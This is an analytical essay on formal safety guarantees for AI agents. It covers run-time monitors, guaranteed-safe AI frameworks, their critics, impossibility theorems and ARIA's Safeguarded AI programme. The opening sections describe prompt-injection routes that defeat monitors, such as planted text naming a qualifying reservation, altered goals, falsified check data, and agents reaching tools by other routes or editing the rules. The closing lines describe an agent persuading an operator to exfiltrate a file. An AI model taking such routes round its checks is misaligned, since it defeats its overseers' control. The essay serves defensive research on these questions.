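In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in the emails, web pages or database entries that an agent reads, and the language model treats that text as an instruction. The planted text can affect the agent's proposals, its goal, or the data that the checks rely on.

A sound monitor blocks any call that breaks a rule, regardless of why the language model proposed it, because it tests the call itself. If planted text leads the airline's agent to try to cancel a reservation without the flown-flight check, Soteria's monitor blocks the call. The lunar theorem holds for any planner, including one an attacker controls. But a monitor doesn't stop a harmful call that satisfies every rule. If the planted text names another reservation that qualifies for cancellation, the agent can make the required checks and cancel it.

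The designer could add a rule that the customer must have asked for that particular cancellation. The monitor would then need a record of the customer's requests, and the attacker must not be able to change that record.

A changed goal is harder to detect. A classical planner that receives the wrong goal returns a correct plan for it, and a verifier approves the plan. Limiting what can influence the goal helps. In Shrestha and colleagues' system, the language model that extracts the goals receives the user's messages and the tool catalogue but not the tool responses, and it must cite the user's words that support each goal. Text hidden in a response therefore can't add a goal directly. It could still supply a false address for a later call, and a malicious tool description could still affect the goals. Shrestha and colleagues didn't test their system against prompt injection or claim that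 it offers protection.

If an attacker controls the data that the checks read, even a sound monitor gives the wrong answer. If the flight database wrongly reports that the passenger hasn't flown, the monitor finds the required call with the required result and allows the cancellation. Soteria can also trace where a value came from, but that doesn't show the value is true. The lunar executor never relies on an inventory, so a falsified one doesn't affect it, but it is still vulnerable to someone swapping the labels on two modules, because the rover identifies modules by reading their labels.

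The monitor guards against bad proposals only when the resulting calls pass through it. The guarantee doesn't hold if the agent can reach a tool by another route, or can edit the rules or the record of calls.

### What researchers have proved and what they have measured

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, survey the safety of robots that handle objects over many steps. They separate formal guarantees from statistical and empirical evidence, and warn against treating a high success rate as evidence of safety. In their terms, the lunar theorem and the proof about impossible requests are formal guarantees under their stated assumptions. The claims that agents finish more tasks under checked plans are empirical.

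The empirical evidence is thin. Dantas and colleagues graded the certainty of the field's nine main claims and gave seven of them the lowest rating, meaning that further studies are likely to change the figures substantially. Each claim rests on one or two studies in a narrow domain, and the verifier tax comes from a single study. Of the 38 studies they reviewed, Dantas and colleagues judged 6 to have a low risk of bias, 14 a moderate risk and 12 a high risk; the other 6 made no empirical claim. They consider run-time monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules, but note that its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a task. In one study of household agents, run-time monitoring reduced unsafe actions by about 65 per cent.

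One weakness of the review is that a single person did the original screening, although three authors later repeated the search to check it. The review found no system that is sound, complete and scalable while also capturing what the rules mean and leaving the agent as useful as before.

For physical robots, Kim and colleagues find little formal support for long tasks that involve contact with objects, and too few benchmarks that measure safety in such tasks. The rover's dropped cargo is a failure of this kind. Its executor checked each action's preconditions correctly, but no precondition described how firmly the gripper held the object.

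## Whether the guarantees can cover general agents in the open world

Some researchers want to hold far more capable AI systems to proofs of this kind, including systems that act through software, machines and people at once. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro make a strong version of the case, arguing that testing can miss a failure that a very capable system later exploits, but no system can do what a proof correctly rules out. They propose having powerful AI write both programs and proofs, and running only the programs whose proofs pass a small, trusted checker. Their examples include DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a permitted area or for a limited time.

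Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a more general framework with three components. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then supplies a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't. ("Safety" here includes any important requirement, not only safety properties in Alpern and Schneider's sense.)

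These components correspond closely to the premises of a planning guarantee:

| Premise | In the framework | What the open world adds |
|---|---|---|
| The model is right | world model | people, other software, and physical processes that nobody can predict exactly |
| The specification matches the intent | safety specification | broad terms such as "harm" |
| The search is sound | verifier | systems that are very hard to prove anything about, such as large neural networks |
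| The executor follows the plan | hardware and run-time monitoring | faults, tampering, and opponents who look for a way round the checks |

The search doesn't have to be sound, because the verifier checks its outputs. More is required of the world model, which has to cover every possible future effect that matters to the specification. For the delivery robot, that means modeling eight locations, but for an AI that gives advice to the public, it includes modeling what people do with the advice.

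### Modelling people and physical processes

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anyone can build such a model. He discusses the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, whose engineers used a verification tool to rule out failures caused by bugs in the on-board software. The proof didn't cover the landing itself or a short circuit in the computer. According to an analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so even perfect software would leave about 80 per cent of the risk.

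Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving that the risk of harmful uses of a DNA sequence stays below some bound. Dickson answers that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating a body of about 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. Simulating a body would also require detailed initial measurements, and a map of one-millionth of a human brain already takes up 1.4 petabytes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a proposal of this kind would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

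A reader commenting on Dickson's post objects that the proposals address narrower questions. A synthesizer that refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens needs no model of the human body, and someone could prove that its software always refuses those sequences. This is a good reply for listed pathogens, but it doesn't help with a new virus, where the broader bound on harm would be needed.

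Nora Ammann replies more generally in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that the model has to be sound but doesn't have to be exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself, and that limit may be all the proof needs. Planners do the same when they list several possible outcomes for a move. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people this way too, with a set of possible behaviours that the plan must be safe against.

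Choosing the set is difficult. Suppose a person works near C on the robot's map. If the model includes the possibility that this person closes the passage from C to D, the lift is still a strong plan. If it also includes the possibility that the person picks the robot up and puts it down in X, every state is unsafe and the planner returns nothing. The first model is less cautious, and to use it the designer has to know that nobody will ever carry the robot off.

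One commenter on Ammann's post calls it "risible" to claim that anyone can build sound models that are tight enough to be useful. Another asks what such a model of human psychology would look like, given that an AI might learn to exploit people. One of Ammann's examples is a table-tennis robot whose designers modelled the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but she notes that it had no certified error bound.

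Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if it can, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. But an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover everything the system might do. The attacker's model could also be a neural network that nobody can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves expect that a model of human behaviour may have to give up either accuracy or interpretability.

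They also point out that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. That is a reason to write the model down, but it doesn't show that the model will be accurate enough for a guarantee.

As a further defence, Ammann proposes a monitor that compares observations with the model and switches to a cautious backup controller if they disagree. The commenter who wrote "risible" likes the monitor but thinks it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. A real guarantee can still need a monitor, because the proof depends on the model and the monitor tests whether the model is accurate. But as in the wet-floor example, a monitor detects an error only after it has had an effect, so the backup controller must be able to keep the system safe from whatever state it is in by then.

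### How strong a guarantee, and for how long

Dickson writes that most advocates of the framework expect proofs of a zero failure rate. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on the British programme described below, replies that this is unfair to Dalrymple and colleagues, because their specifications can allow a harmful outcome with a small probability. He is right that their paper accepts probability bounds, but Dickson had anticipated part of this reply by pointing out that a machine that makes a dangerous pathogen 1 per cent of the time is much less reassuring than one that never does.

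Ammann also counts proofs of convergence as guarantees. These show that an estimate of the risk would become correct with unlimited computation. She calls them weaker because the estimate may have missed something at any given moment. The guarantee for UCT in Monte Carlo tree search has the same weakness.

Errors in the world model also add up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If a policy provably meets its specification in the model for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, the policy should meet the specification in the real world with probability at least

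(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.1 per cent, this is 99 per cent for 10 steps but only 37 per cent for 1,000. So even a fairly good model supports only a short guarantee. Dickson reaches a similar conclusion, that we can hope at most for guarantees about rough approximations over short periods.

Ammann thinks guarantees that cover only a short time can still be useful. An operator could deploy a system for a limited time and shut it down unless it passes verification again. In another design, the verifier checks only that a simple backup controller could still restore safety after the next step or two, much as a real-time planner keeps a path back to a marked state.

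This design works for a vehicle or a power grid if the backup controller can recover from any state the main controller is allowed to reach. But a backup controller can't undo some actions, such as an AI publishing the design of a weapon, and the resulting harm may come months after the verified period has ended.

### Specifying harm

Unlike the delivery robot's specifications, "never harm a person" doesn't name particular states. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about some cases. Their example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful may depend on many facts about the person who follows it. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to find out what the chatbot believes.

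Dickson uses misinformation as an example. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone shows it out of context, so a specification can't rely on whether the content is authentic. The developer also doesn't know who will eventually see the chatbot's answer, and therefore whose minds the model would have to include.

A designer can use a measurable proxy for harm, but a capable planner may find plans that score well on the proxy and are still harmful. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this problem, known as Goodhart's law, and conclude that a specification may have to be very accurate when the system it constrains is good at optimizing. They also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no incentive to keep raising its score.

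Learning the specification from human judgements is difficult because most kinds of data fit several different sets of preferences, even if the amount of data is unlimited. Another option is to write the specification in logic and use a neural network to determine when a term such as "injured" applies. The proof then covers only what the network labels as an injury, so a plan that causes an injury the network doesn't label can pass verification.

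Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. At level 0 there is no specification, and at level 7 the specification encodes everything people might want in every context. Handwritten rules for limited properties, including most of the rules in earlier sections, are at level 3. Constraints on side effects reduce the need to list each harm, but they still depend on the facts in the model.

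A newer proposal would limit how much an AI can raise the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing. This avoids blaming the AI for harm that would have happened anyway. The proposal still needs a definition of a harmful outcome, and the model must also predict what would have happened without the AI's actions.

The framework proposed by Dalrymple and colleagues addresses disagreement about values partly through collective deliberation about which risks are acceptable. Deliberation can give a specification legitimacy and set a numerical limit on, say, deaths per year. But someone still has to translate the result into a formal language, and the errors described in the previous section can occur in that translation.

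### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some critics go further and argue that guarantees for general AI are mathematically impossible. They often cite Rice's theorem (1953), which concerns properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

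Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply a related argument to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. Suppose an algorithm could determine, for any program and input, whether running the program would harm people. Take any program T with any input I, and build this new program:

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    simulate T on input I
    if the simulation ends, harm someone
```

The simulation is harmless, so HaltHarm causes harm if and only if T eventually stops on input I. The harm-detecting algorithm would therefore determine whether any given program stops on a given input. This is the halting problem, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves it, so the harm-detecting algorithm can't exist.

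The argument is valid, but it concerns a method that gives the right answer for every possible program, and none of the guarantees in the earlier sections needs such a method. On a finite model such as the robot's map, a complete search can always determine whether a policy enters X, given enough time and memory. A real computer is also a finite system because its memory is finite, but one gigabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of 8 billion possible states, too many to search in practice.

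A verifier can also accept only programs that come with a valid proof and reject all others, including some that are safe. Such a verifier is sound but incomplete, which is consistent with both theorems. Its users can write their programs so that proofs are easy to find. Soteria takes a similar approach when it rejects every plan with a loop.

In some cases, a system can be made safe without predicting the program's behaviour. Suppose the robot is at A and runs a version of HaltHarm that simulates T and then drives into X. A monitor that blocks every move into X makes the combined system safe whether or not T stops, because the monitor only has to recognize the forbidden move.

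The objection still holds for some systems, because a safe program may have no proof of safety in a given set of axioms. For example, a program could search for a contradiction in the axioms and drive the robot into X if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program is safe, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove that it is.

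Programs like that are rare in practice. More often, developers train a neural network for performance, and nobody knows whether a short proof of its safety exists. A rule that requires proofs would exclude such a network unless something around it, such as a monitor, can provide the guarantee. An agent that writes new programs for itself would also need a new proof for each one. The monitor that made HaltHarm safe relied on a simple test for the forbidden move, and no such test exists for harm in general.

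### The cost of proofs

Even where proofs exist, they have taken a lot of work. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for research proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), gives two examples. The proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. The verified compiler CompCert took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof.

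Dickson expected in 2024 that AI would not help much with this until it was too late. Evidence since then on software proofs goes against his prediction. On a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, ordinary language models wrote code with a valid proof for 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. Ammann reports in her letter *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) that general-purpose AI has since helped to translate the compression library zlib into Lean and prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data.

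The benchmark supplies the specification, so these rates don't measure how well an AI model can decide what to prove. Ammann writes in the same letter that getting specifications and assumptions right for a real system is still "genuinely hard". Making proofs easier to produce doesn't resolve Dickson's objections about biology and human behaviour either, because those concern the world model.

Proofs about neural networks are less advanced. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a method that extracts a trained network's algorithm as Python code. For a network that had learned to add, his group then proved in Dafny that the extracted code adds any two numbers correctly. He calls this a toy example, but argues that building artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as selling a drug without them is. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using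 AI to write verified software, but he thinks it is no substitute for work on the safety of general AI, partly because systems limited to verified tools would be uncompetitive.

### ARIA's programme

ARIA has been testing these ideas since mid-2024 in a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple designed and initially directed. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI act in a safety-critical domain only if its actions came with a mathematical guarantee. A working example was meant to help build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers.

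The programme had three parts: mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. For the tools, ARIA funded 22 theory projects to define languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates. In April 2025 it funded nine teams to work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme and moved the £18 million set aside for it to the tools. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon have many of the abilities the programme had planned to develop, and that ARIA would probably not have found any of the applicants worth funding.

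ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of applications in physical systems such as energy networks, but the first-phase projects continue to their scheduled end. ARIA says it had aimed to show a way of deploying AI that carries much less risk than a general chat service. That aim depended on the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which ARIA now considers false.

Ammann has taken over as director, and Dalrymple has become an adviser. In her May 2026 programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity and keeping physical systems as a later goal. It is due to end in late 2027.

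ARIA says it is still building and testing the toolkit. One application team, which works on pharmaceutical supply chains, has interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of the processes, and is now working with industrial partners. ARIA is also funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove that production-grade software and hardware are secure. This groundwork doesn't yet test the claim that a gatekeeper could control a general agent.

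ARIA says it made the change because of the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence. It does not say that modelling the physical world proved impossible, so the change doesn't settle the argument with Dickson. But the change has moved the programme's next demonstrations to a field where his objections are weakest.

### Where proponents and critics agree

Both sides accept proofs about software with a precise specification, such as operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptographic libraries. Dickson calls formal verification useful for the software in landers and self-driving cars. A commenter on Ammann's post considers much of her plan unworkable without extremely capable AI, but still thinks better software security is worth pursuing.

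The best evidence comes from HACMS, a project the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. It built verified software for vehicles, including a helicopter that can carry a crew, and expert attackers couldn't break it.

According to ARIA, software is easier to model than the physical world because an attacker who can only send bits to a computer has a limited set of ways to affect it, and designers can in principle describe them all. That description leaves out attackers who trick an employee, exploit a badly configured system, compromise a supplier or measure a chip's physical emissions. ARIA estimates that attacks through bits alone account for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks.

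ARIA doesn't rely on the proofs even within these limits. In each eight-week cycle, the teams spend six weeks building and verifying a system, and an independent team then spends a week trying to break it. ARIA's reason is that a specification can be incomplete and the proof's assumptions can fail once the system is in use.

Some of the new projects aim to contain AI agents. A proof that software isolates an agent from the rest of a computer doesn't require a model of the agent's reasoning or a definition of harm. It can hold for any program the agent runs, including HaltHarm. But the proof covers only what the agent can do through that software. The agent could still persuade an operator to copy a file out for it without breaking the isolation.
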